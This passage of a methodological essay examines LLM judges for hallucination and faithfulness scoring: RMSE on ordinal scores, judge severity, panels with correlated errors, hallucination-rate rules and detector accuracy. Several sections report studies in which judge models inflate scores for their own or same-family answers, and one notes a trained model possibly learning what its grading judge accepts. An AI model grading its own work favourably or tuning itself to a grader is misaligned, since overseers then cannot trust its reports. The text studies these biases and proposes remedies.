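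Even a well-fitting Rasch model leaves a good deal unexplained. In *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment*, Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026) fitted one to the scores that 17 small open models gave to the SummEval news summaries. Its predictions had an RMSE of 0.83 points. They marked a summary as hard to judge on a given criterion if its scores differed from the predictions by more than the overall median. On consistency with the source, the criterion closest to faithfulness, 74.7% of summaries were hard for the language models and 50.8% were hard for human raters. Correcting for each model's overall severity would therefore not make these models interchangeable with human raters on that criterion.

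### The case for averaging anyway

Stevens did not want to ban averages of ordinal data. He wrote that they often lead to "fruitful results" and are wrong only to the extent that the steps between categories are unequal. Some statisticians reject his scale types altogether. Velleman and Wilkinson, in *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading*, object that people who apply the scale types to data analysis ignore both the early criticisms and decades of later work.

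*Better Assumptions, Stronger Conclusions* (Syiem and Velloso, 2026) reviews the dispute over Likert data. Rensis Likert recommended adding up or averaging a person's responses to several related items. Defenders of this practice argue that the conclusions hold because the combined score behaves enough like a measurement and standard methods are robust enough. Liddell and Kruschke disagree, and report that averaging several items doesn't reduce the errors. But both sides largely agree that a single item should not be treated as metric.

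The judge's score is closer to a single Likert item than to a Likert scale. A Likert scale combines different questions about the same person, so the quirks of one question may offset those of another. An RMSE combines many answers, but the judge scores them all with the same rubric. If the rubric makes the step from 5 to 4 too large, it does so for every answer, and a bigger sample won't correct it.

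Equal spacing is sometimes a fair approximation. A rubric could define its levels by the number of contradicted claims, with a 5 for none, a 4 for one, a 3 for two and so on. Each step down then means one more error, until the bottom level, which has to cover four or more, though the steps may not be equal in harm. The approximation also does little damage when one model dominates the other, because the spacing affects only the size of the gap. When RMSE is computed against human scores, the aim is often just for the judge to reproduce the official ratings. Even Linacre, who developed the main alternative, writes that a root mean square difference "can work fine" for that.

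When none of these applies, the evaluator can state a penalty for each level. RMSE already implies a set of penalties, so this only makes the choice explicit. The penalties below are invented, and only comparisons within a row are meaningful.

| Purpose | Cost of scores 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 | Mean cost, Model A | Mean cost, Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared shortfall, as in RMSE | 0, 1, 4, 9, 16 | 1.0 | 3.6 |
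| Plain shortfall, as in the mean score | 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Medical information, where a confident contradiction could injure someone | 0, 1, 5, 20, 100 | 1.0 | 20.5 |
| Encyclopedia entries, where an editor must redo any entry with an error | 0, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1.0 | 0.3 |

A medical company should choose A and an encyclopedia should choose B. Both could work this out from the number of answers at each level, but not from the RMSE.

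### Alternatives to RMSE

Some summaries use only the order of the scores. Each gives up something that RMSE keeps.

| Summary | Result for Models A and B | What it loses |
|---|---|---|
| Full distribution | A: all 4s. B: 70% 5s, 10% 3s, 20% 1s | A single number for ranking models |
| Share scoring at least 4 | A: 100%. B: 70% | Differences between levels on the same side of the cutoff |
| Median | A: 4. B: 5 | B's three low scores |
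| Chance that a random answer from one model outscores a random answer from the other | B wins 70% of the time, A 30% | How large each win is |

The full distribution takes only five numbers to report, and readers can calculate all the other summaries from it, including an RMSE with any shortfalls they choose. Cumulative shares are easier to state briefly, but the ranking can depend on the cutoff. A has the larger share of answers scoring at least 4, while B has the larger share scoring 5, so the evaluator should fix the cutoff before seeing the results.

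Rank tests check whether one set of scores tends to be higher than another. They ignore the size of the differences between scores, so they can miss real differences. Syiem and Velloso also warn that some of these tests are not purely ordinal. The Wilcoxon signed-rank test, often used when two models answer the same questions, subtracts one score from the other before ranking the differences, so it again assumes that the categories are evenly spaced.

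Ordinal regression keeps more of the information in the scores. Its most common form, the cumulative model, assumes a continuous quantity behind the scores and estimates the thresholds that divide it into levels. In an example from Bürkner and Vuorre, the quantity follows a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the second level lies between thresholds at −1 and 1, so about 68% of responses fall in that level. An evaluator can add the question, the judge and the rated model as predictors, and can let the spread differ between rated models, which would help to distinguish A from B. The drawbacks are that the results are in units few readers understand, the method assumes a shape for the hidden distribution, and it needs enough answers at every level. Bürkner and Vuorre add that checking whether a simple average is good enough often requires fitting an ordinal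 model anyway, so the evaluator may as well use it.

Some measures of agreement between a judge and human raters are designed for ordered categories. Plain kappa, which corrects agreement for chance, treats all disagreements as equally bad, however far apart the scores are. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026) therefore also reports linearly weighted kappa, which penalises larger disagreements more. But the penalty grows by the same amount with each step between categories, so this measure also assumes that the categories are equally spaced.

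Krippendorff's alpha, another measure of agreement, has an ordinal form that bases the distance between two levels on how many ratings lie at and between them. *Rating Roulette* (2025) uses it to measure how consistently judges repeat their own scores. Suppose 100 ratings consist of sixty 5s, twenty 4s, ten 3s, five 2s and five 1s. The distance between a 5 and a 4 is 60 + 20 minus half of that total, or 40, and the same calculation gives a distance of 5 between a 2 and a 1. The distances are then squared, so confusing a 5 with a 4 counts 64 times as much as confusing a 2 with a 1. This method avoids an arbitrary numbering, but it gives the least weight to disagreements among the rare, low-scoring answers, where accuracy matters most in a test for hallucination.

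## Judges that favour their own answers

Choosing a judge is unusually hard for knowledge faithfulness. The judge most likely to share the rated model's knowledge is that model itself, or another from the same developer. If a model always dates the Tay Bridge disaster to 1878, a judge that has learned the same wrong date will correctly give the answer "1878" a 5 for knowledge faithfulness, even without a record of what the model knows. But a related judge may also favour text like its own, and may overlook a slip because it tends to make the same one.

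If the prompt includes the record needed to check an answer, a judge from any developer can score that answer correctly. Using a judge from the same developer as the model being scored then adds little benefit but still has drawbacks, such as the judge favouring that model's answers.

Favouritism is mainly a risk with long answers. If two models both reply with only "1878", a judge that doesn't know which model wrote which answer can't favour its own.

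### Four effects on a judge's scores

| Effect | What the judge does | How to identify it |
|---|---|---|
| Severity | Scores all answers lower than other raters do (or higher, if lenient) | Compare average scores on the same answers |
| Self-preference | Scores its own answers higher than their quality warrants | Check whether its gap from other raters is more favourable for its own answers than for everyone else's |
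| Family preference | Does the same for other models from its developer | Make the same comparison for those models, leaving out its own answers |
| Shared errors | Makes the same mistakes as other judges, or as the rated model | Compare the scores with trusted labels and count how often the mistakes coincide |

A judge's severity can hide its self-preference. Suppose human raters give the answers of two models the same average score, 4.0. One of the models then acts as the judge and gives its own answers an average of 3.8 and the other model's 3.4. It doesn't appear to favour its own answers, because it scored them lower than the human raters did. But it scored them only 0.2 points lower, compared with 0.6 points lower for the other model's answers, which is a self-preference of 0.4 points.

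### Harsh and lenient judges

In Sunkavalli's study of student essays marked out of 1,000, the twelve judges' average scores ranged from 189 points below the human scores (Claude Sonnet 4.6) to 30 points above them (Llama 3.3 70B). This spread of 219 points is equivalent to almost 0.9 points on a scale from 1 to 5. The human scores came from practice websites that didn't document their markers, so the human baseline is uncertain, but this doesn't affect the spread between judges.

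Correlations with the human scores did not show this, because adding or subtracting a constant doesn't change a correlation. All twelve judges had correlations between 0.47 and 0.56, so an evaluator who chose by correlation alone could pick a judge at either extreme.

Severity also changed between versions of the same model. Switching the judge from Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 lowered the average score by 133 points, so an evaluator who updated the judge halfway through a project would see a large drop in the scores of unchanged essays.

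A judge's severity can change how models compare on RMSE, even when the same judge rates every model. It doesn't change how they compare on mean score if the judge lowers every score by the same amount. Suppose Model A has ten 4s and Model C has nine 5s and one 1, and a harsher judge lowers every score by one level except the 1, which can't go any lower.

| | RMSE, original judge | RMSE, harsher judge |
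|---|---|---|
| Model A | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| Model C | 1.26 | 1.58 |

Model A is ahead under the original judge, but Model C is ahead under the harsher one, even though the harsher judge favours neither model. Model C is ahead under both judges when the models are ranked by mean score.

#### A lead that disappeared with a new judge

In the pilot study *When the Knowledge Runs Out*, Claude Haiku 4.5 led Llama 3.1 8B by 0.10 when Haiku itself was the judge, but trailed it by 0.02 when Claude Sonnet 5.5 was the judge.

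Much of this apparent self-preference comes from the new judge being stricter with both models. It found unsupported additions in 56% of the relevant parts of Haiku's answers, compared with 25% when Haiku was the judge. For Llama's answers, the figure rose from 26% to 41%.

The increase was 31 percentage points for Haiku's answers and 15 for the other model's, which is consistent with some self-preference. But the paper cautions that the two models write differently and that the data can't separate the effect of this difference from self-preference. Haiku's additions may have been subtler, so a weaker judge would have missed them whoever wrote them. Both judges also came from Anthropic, so the experiment couldn't detect a preference for Claude models in general.

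### Holding quality fixed

A judge that rates its own answers highest may be right. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, had eight models answer 620 clinical questions from physicians. Each model then ranked each question's eight answers without seeing who had written them. Claude Opus 5 ranked its own answers above 99.4% of the competing ones. This does not by itself show an extreme bias, because the eight judges together also ranked its answers first by a wide margin. Qwen 3.8 27B ranked its own answers above only 18.8% of the others, but its answers were the weakest of the eight.

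To hold quality fixed, the researchers compared different judges' rankings of the same answer. For each answer, they averaged the ranks given by the seven other judges and subtracted the rank given by the judge that wrote it. A positive result means the judge placed its own answer closer to the top than the others did on average.

All eight judges moved their own answers up, by an average of 1.22 places. The largest effect was 2.94 places, for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Claude Opus 5 moved its own answers up by 0.97 places, and Qwen 3.8 27B, whose answers were weak, still moved them up by 0.32. The judges consistently disagreed in favour of their own answers, but the physicians' review of the answers was still incomplete, so these figures don't show which judges were right.

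The judges also scored the answers from 0 to 5, and the scores sometimes gave the opposite result from the ranks. GPT-5.6 Terra, another OpenAI model, scored its own answers 0.75 points lower than the other judges did, yet ranked them 2.22 places higher. A likely explanation is that Terra is a severe judge but less severe with itself, as in the example of 3.8 and 3.4. Severity doesn't affect the ranks because each judge has the same eight places to give. The recipe for knowledge faithfulness uses scores, so testing it for self-preference requires subtracting the judge's severity.

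The same mistake can affect estimates of family preference. Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, had four families of open models judge pairs of answers. If family preference is measured as a judge's support for its own family minus its support for the others, Qwen judges favoured their family by 16 percentage points and Yi judges showed no preference. But these results correlated at 0.95 with the quality of each family's answers, so they mostly measured quality.

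Awuni and colleagues then found that all four families' answers received more support from their own family's judge than from the other judges. The difference was 3.4 percentage points for Llama, 7.6 for both Qwen and Yi, and 8.4 for Gemma. No judge rated its own answers, so self-preference in the strict sense can't explain these results. Adding human judgements of quality to the analysis didn't reduce the effect, although the two human raters agreed on only two thirds of the pairs.

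Ansari and colleagues also found a family effect of 1.27 places, but their calculation included each judge's ranking of its own answers. The figure therefore doesn't show whether a judge favours answers from other models in its family as much as its own.

### A statistical model with human scores

Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, estimated severity, self-preference and family preference together, using human scores to hold quality fixed. Their model predicts the score that judge *j* gives to model *m*'s answer to prompt *i* on criterion *d*:

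$$\tilde{S}_{idmj} = \alpha + \delta_j + \beta_j S_{idm} + \gamma_j \mathbf{1}[m = j] + \lambda_{F(j)} \mathbf{1}[m \text{ is a sibling of } j] + \eta_d + \varepsilon_{idmj}$$

- *S*ᵢ𝒹ₘ is the average human score for the same answer, and *β*ⱼ measures how strongly the judge's scores follow it.
- *δ*ⱼ is a constant for each judge, which captures severity or leniency.
- *γ*ⱼ is self-preference. The bracket next to it equals 1 if the judge wrote the answer and 0 otherwise.
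- *λ* is family preference. Its bracket equals 1 only for answers by other models in the judge's family.
- *α* and *η*𝒹 are constants for the whole dataset and for each criterion, and *ε* is the remaining error.

In the paper's illustration, *β* is 0.8, *γ* is 0.25 and the other terms are zero. If two answers both have a human score of 0.5, the judge gives 0.40 to another model's answer and 0.65 to its own, a self-preference of 0.25.

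The researchers collected answers to 596 prompts from nine models: three versions of Claude, two of GPT, two of Llama and two from Mistral. The prompts came from question-answering and summarising tasks. All nine models judged the resulting 5,364 answers on six criteria, and three trained people rated each answer on the same criteria.

One criterion, source faithfulness, was how much of the information in the output was in the input or the retrieved passages, or easy to infer from them using common sense. The five possible answers ranged from none of it to all of it. Human raters could also choose "not applicable" for requests that didn't call for an answer based on a particular text. Instead of this option, the judges' prompt had a note that a model could use its own knowledge for these requests.

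Both GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet favoured their own answers. The two older Claude models showed almost no self-preference, and Llama 3 8B scored its own answers too low, especially for faithfulness. GPT and Claude judges also favoured answers from other models in their own family, while Llama and Mistral judges did not.

Spiliopoulou and colleagues estimate the self-preference at around 0.02 on scores converted to a scale with a maximum of 1, or roughly a tenth of a point on a scale from 1 to 5. This is much smaller than the differences in severity between essay judges. But most of the models' average scores were between 0.90 and 1.0, so a bonus of 0.02 is at least a fifth of the typical distance from a perfect score. It is also similar to the gap between GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

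The results held up when the researchers controlled for length and when they used ordinal regression instead of a linear model. They got similar estimates when they replaced the human scores with scores from judges from other families.

The human scores are a weak reference for faithfulness in particular. All three raters agreed on 83% of the answers, but mostly because nearly every answer got a high score. Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.15. If the human scores are noisy, the statistical model can't fully account for differences in answer quality and may count some of those differences as self-preference. The paper acknowledges that this could inflate its estimates.

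### Recognition, familiarity or better answers

Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, proposed that models favour their own text because they recognise it. They had GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 summarise news articles. Each model then had to pick its own summary from a pair and, in a separate test, the better one. GPT-4 identified its own summary 73.5% of the time. Training GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 on summaries of 500 articles raised their accuracy above 90%, and the better a model became at recognising its summaries, the more it preferred them.

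The researchers described this as initial evidence. They had no independent measure of which summaries were better, and a correlation can't prove that recognition causes the preference.

In *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) addressed the question of quality by using mathematics, factual multiple-choice questions and programming tasks, whose answers can be checked. They looked at pairs in which exactly one answer was correct. When Qwen2.5-72B preferred its own answer in mathematics, it was right to do so about 97% of the time. But when its own answer was wrong, it still chose that answer 86% of the time in mathematics and 73% of the time on the factual questions.

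Those last figures could have a simpler cause than favouritism, because a model that got a question wrong may rate a wrong answer highly whoever wrote it. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, tested this by replacing the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question. On the factual questions, Qwen2.5-72B gave its own wrong answers an average 62% probability of being the better answer, compared with about 43% for other models' wrong answers. Only the difference of 19 percentage points is evidence of self-preference.

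Across 37,448 comparisons, 10.4% of the self-preference measured by earlier methods remained after this correction. It mostly disappeared in mathematics, but some remained for factual questions, translation and tests of truthfulness. On the news summaries that Panickssery and colleagues had used, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 gave their own inferior summaries 18 to 23 points less support than other models' inferior summaries. However, GPT-5, a model from the same family, classified these summaries as inferior.

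These results don't necessarily conflict with the consistent self-preference that Ansari and colleagues found. Their judges were newer and compared long medical answers without a reference, which leaves more room for taste. A judge of knowledge faithfulness can check answers against a record, so its task is closer to the tasks with verifiable answers. But some self-preference remained on factual questions, so a record may not eliminate it.

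It also looks less likely that judges favour their own answers mainly because they recognise them. When Ansari and colleagues told the judges which model had written each answer, self-preference fell slightly, from 1.24 to 1.15 places. If recognition were the main cause, self-preference should have risen.

Familiarity is a better-supported explanation. Awuni and colleagues measured how predictable each answer was to the judge. On average, judges assigned each token about twice the probability when the answer came from their own family rather than another. Accounting for predictability reduced the estimated family preference by 61%, which suggests that the two are closely linked but doesn't prove that predictability causes the preference.

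### The effect on RMSE

Self-preference distorts RMSE most when the judge inflates the scores of its own worst answers. Model B has seven 5s, one 3 and two 1s, for an RMSE of 1.90. If a judge that favours Model B raises the two 1s to 3, the three non-zero squared shortfalls are each 4, and the RMSE falls to √1.2, or 1.10. The mean score rises from 4.0 to 4.4, but the new scores hide most of the evidence of severe hallucination.

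That average bonus of 0.4 points is several times the self-preference in *Play Favorites*. An average bonus of 0.1 points is closer to the published figure and amounts to one point across ten answers. The RMSE falls to 1.70 if that point raises one of the 1s to a 2, but only to 1.82 if it raises the 3 to a 4.

A judge's average bias towards its own answers can understate the problem when most answers are perfect. The judge can't raise a score of 5, so all the inflation falls on the few imperfect answers, where it is larger than the average. Evaluators should check self-preference separately on answers that other raters scored 1 or 2.

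### Using a judge from another family

The most direct remedy is to choose a judge unrelated to the rated model. This removes self-preference and family preference, and the record supplies knowledge the judge may lack. When the evaluation compares several models, the judge should be unrelated to all of them. For example, neither a Claude judge nor a GPT judge is neutral in a comparison of Claude and GPT.

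An unrelated judge can still be severe or lenient, and it may favour text written by language models in general. The blog post *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* describes a test of Qwen 3.6-27B on critiques of arguments about subjects such as philosophy and AI safety. A human expert had rated 100 of the critiques as very poor. Before any special training, Qwen scored 29% of the poor critiques written by models at least 0.9 out of 1, but only 10% of those written by people.

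With 58 model-written critiques and 42 human-written ones, those rates amount to about 17 critiques against 4. The comparison also isn't quite fair, because the researchers had used judge models to filter the model-written critiques before adding them to the dataset, so the ones that remained were more likely to be the kind that judges overrate. Still, training on expert ratings reduced both rates to 0%, so the judge could learn to reject these critiques.

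For knowledge faithfulness, all the answers come from models, so a general preference for model-written text wouldn't favour one answer over another. But it could make fluent but unfaithful answers from every model score too high.

### Why panels help less than expected

Another remedy, proposed in *Replacing Judges with Juries* (2024), is to combine the scores of several different models. This reduces the effect of any one model's self-preference. If one of three judges adds 0.3 points to the scores of its own answers and the others are neutral, the average score for those answers rises by 0.1 points.

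A panel reduces random error much less if its members make the same mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured this with nine models from seven families. They classified pairs of sentences, for example by whether one contradicted the other, and Kohli compared the results with the majority view of 100 people. If *n* judges have errors with an average correlation of *ρ*, they carry about as much information as this number of independent judges:

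$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

The average correlation *ρ* between the judges' errors was 0.39, so the nine judges were equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2, independent ones. Adding more judges of the same kind could not raise this above 1/*ρ*, or about 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 pairs; if their errors had been independent, this would have happened on fewer than one. On one of the three datasets, the panel was right 77.7% of the time, while its best member was right 84.2% of the time. Some pairs were ambiguous even to people, but differences in difficulty explained only a small part of the panel's shortfall.

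The same arithmetic applies to RMSE. In the earlier example, noise from a single judge raised the RMSE from 0.5 to 0.86. Averaging nine judges would lower it to 0.55 if their errors were independent, but only to 0.69 if their errors were as correlated as in Kohli's panel.

Choosing judges from different developers doesn't guarantee independence. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and xAI's Grok 4.5 on choosing the better of two responses. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors correlated at 0.56, so the three were equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges. Among the six leading models in the study, errors were about as correlated across developers as within one. *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of product data, found a lower correlation across model families (0.34) than within them (0.53). Even so, its 21 combinations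 of model and prompt were equivalent to only about 2.6 independent votes.

Hossain and colleagues added five small open models to a panel of the six leading ones, which raised the panel's worth from 1.9 to 3.8 independent judges. But independent errors are of limited use if they come from much weaker judges, and the larger panel wasn't always the most accurate. On one of the two datasets, the majority vote of all eleven models was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for GPT, Claude and Grok alone.

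Awuni and colleagues found that changing a panel's membership altered 18.5% of pairwise outcomes relative to a panel balanced between families. An evaluator could stop judges from scoring models in their own family, but then different models would have different judges. A Claude model scored by GPT and Gemini might do worse than a GPT model scored by Claude and Gemini only because the GPT judge is harsher than the Claude judge. The evaluator would have to adjust for the judges' severity, for example with the Rasch model, or have the same judges, from families not being rated, score every model.

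### Hiding the author

Evaluators should hide the name of the model that wrote each answer, since this takes no extra work, but it won't remove self-preference. The names were hidden in Ansari and colleagues' study, and the average bias was still 1.22 places. *UDA* (2025), a study of judges that compare pairs of answers, reports that showing real names reduced self-preference in large models but increased it in smaller ones.

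Paraphrasing the answers could also disguise their style, and Panickssery and colleagues suggested it as a test of whether recognition causes self-preference. The evidence that it would help is weak. In the study of critiques, Qwen's ratings barely changed after rewriting, so the exact wording probably didn't cause it to overrate poor critiques. Paraphrasing is also risky when the score depends on details. If the paraphrase turns "in 1878" into "around 1878", a flat contradiction of the record becomes a hedged one, and its score under the example rubric rises from 1 to 2.

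Changing the instructions doesn't reliably help either. When Ansari and colleagues removed their rubric, the average self-preference was 1.26 places, almost the same as with it. Chen and colleagues reported that judges favoured their own wrong answers less often when they reasoned at length before deciding. But when Roytburg and colleagues repeated the test with their correction, the benefit was inconsistent, and self-preference increased in some of the Qwen models.

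Removing the prose before scoring is a more promising option for this recipe. A separate model can reduce each answer to a short list of claims, such as "year of collapse: 1878", as Ren and colleagues do when they test whether models lie. The judge then sees nearly the same format for every answer and has less style to favour. The list must keep any expressions of doubt, because the rubric treats a guess differently from a confident statement. The model that makes the list should also be unrelated to the rated model, since a related one could leave out the same mistakes that a related judge would overlook.

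## How far the score tracks real factual errors

A model can have a perfect RMSE and still make many factual errors if it faithfully reports false beliefs. For example, two models might each answer 100 questions, with one fact per answer. Model X has false beliefs about 20 of the answers and reports all its beliefs faithfully. Model Y knows all 100 answers but badly misstates 10 of them, and the judge gives each of those a 1.

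| | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|
| False beliefs | 20 | 0 |
| Answers that contradict the model's belief | 0 | 10 |
| RMSE from the top score | 0 | 1.26 |
| Factual error rate | 20% | 10% |

X ranks ahead on RMSE, although it gives twice as many false answers. The judge scored every answer correctly, so a better judge wouldn't change the ranking.

If a model always answers, and always with a single fact, its error rate is:

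$$\text{factual error rate} = (1-b)\,u + b\,(1-r)$$

Here *b* is the share of questions on which the model's belief is false, *u* is the share of its true beliefs that it misstates, and *r* is the share of its false beliefs for which it happens to give the true answer. This gives 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × 1 = 20% for X and 1 × 0.1 + 0 = 10% for Y.

The RMSE depends on how often answers depart from beliefs, but it does not measure how many of those beliefs are false. An evaluator can estimate *b* separately by checking the records of the model's knowledge against a reliable source, much as Ren and colleagues compare a model's beliefs with the truth.

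RMSE is a better guide to changes in one model's error rate, as long as the model's beliefs stay the same. Suppose a model has 20 false beliefs and also misstates 10 of its 80 true ones, so it gives 30 false answers out of 100. If its developers halve the misstatements, the RMSE falls from 1.26 to 0.89 and the error rate from 30% to 25%. Reducing the RMSE to zero would still leave an error rate of 20%, because the model would still state its 20 false beliefs.

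### Turning scores into a hallucination rate

A rate is easier to understand than an RMSE, but the evaluator has to decide which scores count as hallucinations. In the earlier example, Model A had ten 4s, and Model B had seven 5s, one 3 and two 1s. Three possible rules give very different results:

| Counting rule | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Any score below 5 | 100% | 30% |
| Only scores of 1 and 2 | 0% | 20% |
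| 100% minus the mean score as a percentage of 5 | 20% | 20% |

No fixed formula can convert an RMSE into one of these rates, but an RMSE does set limits. Each answer below the top score adds between 1 and 16 to the sum of squared shortfalls, so the share of such answers is at least RMSE²/16 and at most RMSE². With an RMSE of 1.00, that share could be anywhere from 6.25% to 100%. Answers that score 1 or 2 add at least 9 each, so their share can't exceed RMSE²/9, or about 11% for the same RMSE. A low RMSE therefore rules out many severe contradictions, provided the scores are right.

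#### Subtracting the mean score

*PRISM* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses the third rule for open-ended questions. A judge scores each answer from 0 to 5, and the researchers convert the score to a percentage and subtract it from 100. For closed questions, which have a fixed set of answers, they subtract the accuracy from 100. They then average the results over four categories. Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest overall figure, 13.90%.

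One wrong answer to a closed question counts as much as five open-ended answers that each score a 4, so that figure is not the share of answers that contain a hallucination. Two of the four equally weighted categories also cover faulty reasoning and failure to follow instructions, such as a limit on length. A model could therefore improve its figure by keeping to length limits more often, without getting any more facts right.

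#### Using a cutoff

In *Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning*, Chaduvula, Radwan and colleagues (2026) study models trained on pairs of answers in which one is marked as better. GPT-4o-mini scores the factual reliability of the trained models' answers from 0 to 10, and the hallucination rate is the share of answers that score below 5.

The paper also reports mean scores, which sometimes improve even as the hallucination rate gets worse. After standard preference training, Gemma-2-9B's mean score rose slightly, from 8.00 to 8.04, but its hallucination rate also rose, from 7.2% to 9.2%. Both measures rose for Qwen2.5-14B as well. An evaluator who looked only at the means would conclude that both models had become a little more reliable.

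The researchers compared GPT-4o-mini's scores with human annotations on a sample of answers and found a correlation of 0.8. This suggests that the judge ranks answers much as humans do, but it doesn't show that the cutoff for hallucination is in the right place. A judge that scored every answer one point too low would have the same correlation, yet every answer that deserved a 5 would count as a hallucination.

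The paper's own training method cut Qwen2.5-14B's hallucination rate, as judged by GPT-4o-mini, from 7.2% to 0.8%. On multiple-choice questions from TruthfulQA, which are scored without a judge, the share of wrong answers fell proportionally less, from 50.0% to 41.5%. The two results aren't directly comparable because the questions are different. But GPT-4o-mini also labelled the training data, so the model may partly have learned what that judge accepts.

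#### Two rules applied to the same models

In *TrueBrief*, Lakara, Shi and Silavong (2026) give enough information to compare two counting rules on real models. They trained small models to write more faithful summaries. GPT-4o split each summary into statements and checked them against the source. The score is the share of faithful statements, so it measures faithfulness to the source and isn't an ordinal rating. In one experiment, the researchers counted a summary as hallucinated if its score was below 0.9.

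| Size of model (parameters) | Average score | 100% minus the average | Summaries scoring below 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 0.77 | 23% | 76% |
| 1.5 billion | 0.86 | 14% | 52% |
| 3 billion | 0.93 | 7% | 31% |

The last column covers 100 summaries per model, and the averages may come from a larger sample. Even so, the hallucination rates under the two rules differ by a factor of three to five. Both rules rank the models in the same order, but the largest model's rate is 7% under one and 31% under the other, which would give readers very different impressions of it.

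With this cutoff, the result also depends on the summary's length. A single unfaithful statement counts as a hallucination in a summary of five statements, which scores 0.8, but not in a summary of ten, which scores 0.9.

#### Reporting frequency and severity separately

The *LLM-as-Judge Framework for Evaluating Tone-Induced Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* avoids the conversion by reporting two numbers. It shows models images in which what they have to identify is missing or unreadable, such as a badge with a blurred name, so any specific answer is a fabrication. It uses fixed rules to count how often a model gives a specific answer, and a judge to rate how confident and detailed each response is.

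The design is sensible, but the two figures are not fully separate. The average rating includes refusals, which get a 1, so it falls both when a model fabricates less often and when its fabrications are milder. Averaging only the fabricated answers would isolate severity.

The paper also gives conflicting rates for some models. InternVL2.5-8B's rate is 14.40% in a table but 3.42% in the text. Its average rating was 1.13, so at most 6.5% of its responses could have scored 3 or more, which the rubric treats as hallucinated. Either the lower rate is correct or the judge scored more than half of the responses that the rules flagged below 3.

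#### Human labels need a counting rule too

In *FaithBench*, Bao, Li and colleagues (2025) had 11 annotators, most of them specialists, mark hallucinations in 750 summaries by ten models. They used three labels. "Unwanted" hallucinations contradict the source or add something neither in the source nor true. "Benign" ones aren't in the source but are supported by general knowledge or reasoning, and "questionable" ones are open to dispute. Each summary's overall label was the worst that any annotator gave to any part of it. The table shows three models' hallucination rates, with their ranks among the ten in brackets.

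| Model | Unwanted only | Unwanted and questionable | All three |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 40.0% (1) | 53.3% (1) | 66.7% (2) |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 44.0% (2) | 53.3% (1) | 61.3% (1) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 48.0% (3) | 61.3% (4) | 82.7% (7) |

The rates are high because the researchers chose summaries on which automatic detectors disagreed. They don't apply to summaries in general.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet drops from third to seventh when benign hallucinations are counted. In 21% of its summaries, the worst fault was an addition that the annotators considered acceptable and supported by general knowledge. A measure of source faithfulness should penalise these additions, but a factual error rate shouldn't. The ranking therefore depends on which of the two is measured, even though people did all the labelling.

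### How well judges detect known errors

To test whether a judge's scores separate good answers from bad ones, researchers run the judge on text in which people have already identified the errors, or in which the researchers have planted errors themselves. Most of these tests concern faithfulness to a source, so they show whether a judge can compare two texts but not whether it can recognise a false statement about the world.

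*Evaluating Evaluation Metrics* (Kulkarni, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared several automatic measures with human labels on five sets of answers based on supplied text. GPT-4, which gave a yes or no, was the most consistent. Its weighted F1, which penalizes both missed hallucinations and false alarms, averaged 0.74 and ranged from 0.66 to 0.84. A perfect judge would score 1, and random guessing scored between 0.50 and 0.56.

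Critic, a smaller classifier trained on dialogue, did better than GPT-4 on two of the sets. It scored 0.83 on one, compared with 0.77 for GPT-4, and 0.74 on the other, compared with 0.71 for GPT-4. But it scored 0.49 on a third set, no better than guessing, so a judge that does well on one kind of text may fail on another.

In one example from the paper, whose subtitle calls hallucination detection a "mirage", two of the measures labelled every answer in two of the sets as hallucinated. Most of those answers were hallucinated, so these measures usually agreed with the better ones, even though they hadn't separated hallucinated answers from the rest. A judge scoring mostly good answers could look accurate in the same way by giving nearly all of them a 5.

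Balanced accuracy avoids this problem by averaging the share of hallucinated outputs that the judge catches and the share of clean outputs that it accepts. A judge that gives every output the same label gets 50%.

#### Hard cases

On the summaries that Bao and colleagues collected, the best detector, which used GPT-4o to check each claim separately, had a balanced accuracy of only 62.3%. When GPT-4o judged whole summaries, it scored 56.2% with a simple prompt and 52.2% with one that asked for step-by-step reasoning. Most detectors erred mainly by accepting summaries that contained unwanted hallucinations.

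These results understate how well the judges do on ordinary text. The researchers used GPT-4o as one of the detectors to select difficult summaries, so the set contains many cases GPT-4o was likely to get wrong. Tamber, Bao and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards*, tested GPT-4o with a similar prompt on three other sets of summaries and found a balanced accuracy between 80% and 85%.

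The human labels are also uncertain. Before the annotators discussed their disagreements, their agreement was sometimes no better than chance. After discussion, Krippendorff's alpha was 0.75 for telling unwanted hallucinations from consistent summaries, and lower when the borderline categories were included.

Tamber and colleagues then developed a better judge, FaithJudge. Before it assesses a summary, it reads nine other summaries of the same article in which people have marked the hallucinations. With OpenAI's o3-mini as the judge, balanced accuracy on the difficult set reached 84.0%, compared with 68.8% for the best judge without these examples. Both figures leave out the questionable and benign cases, so they aren't comparable with the 62.3% above.

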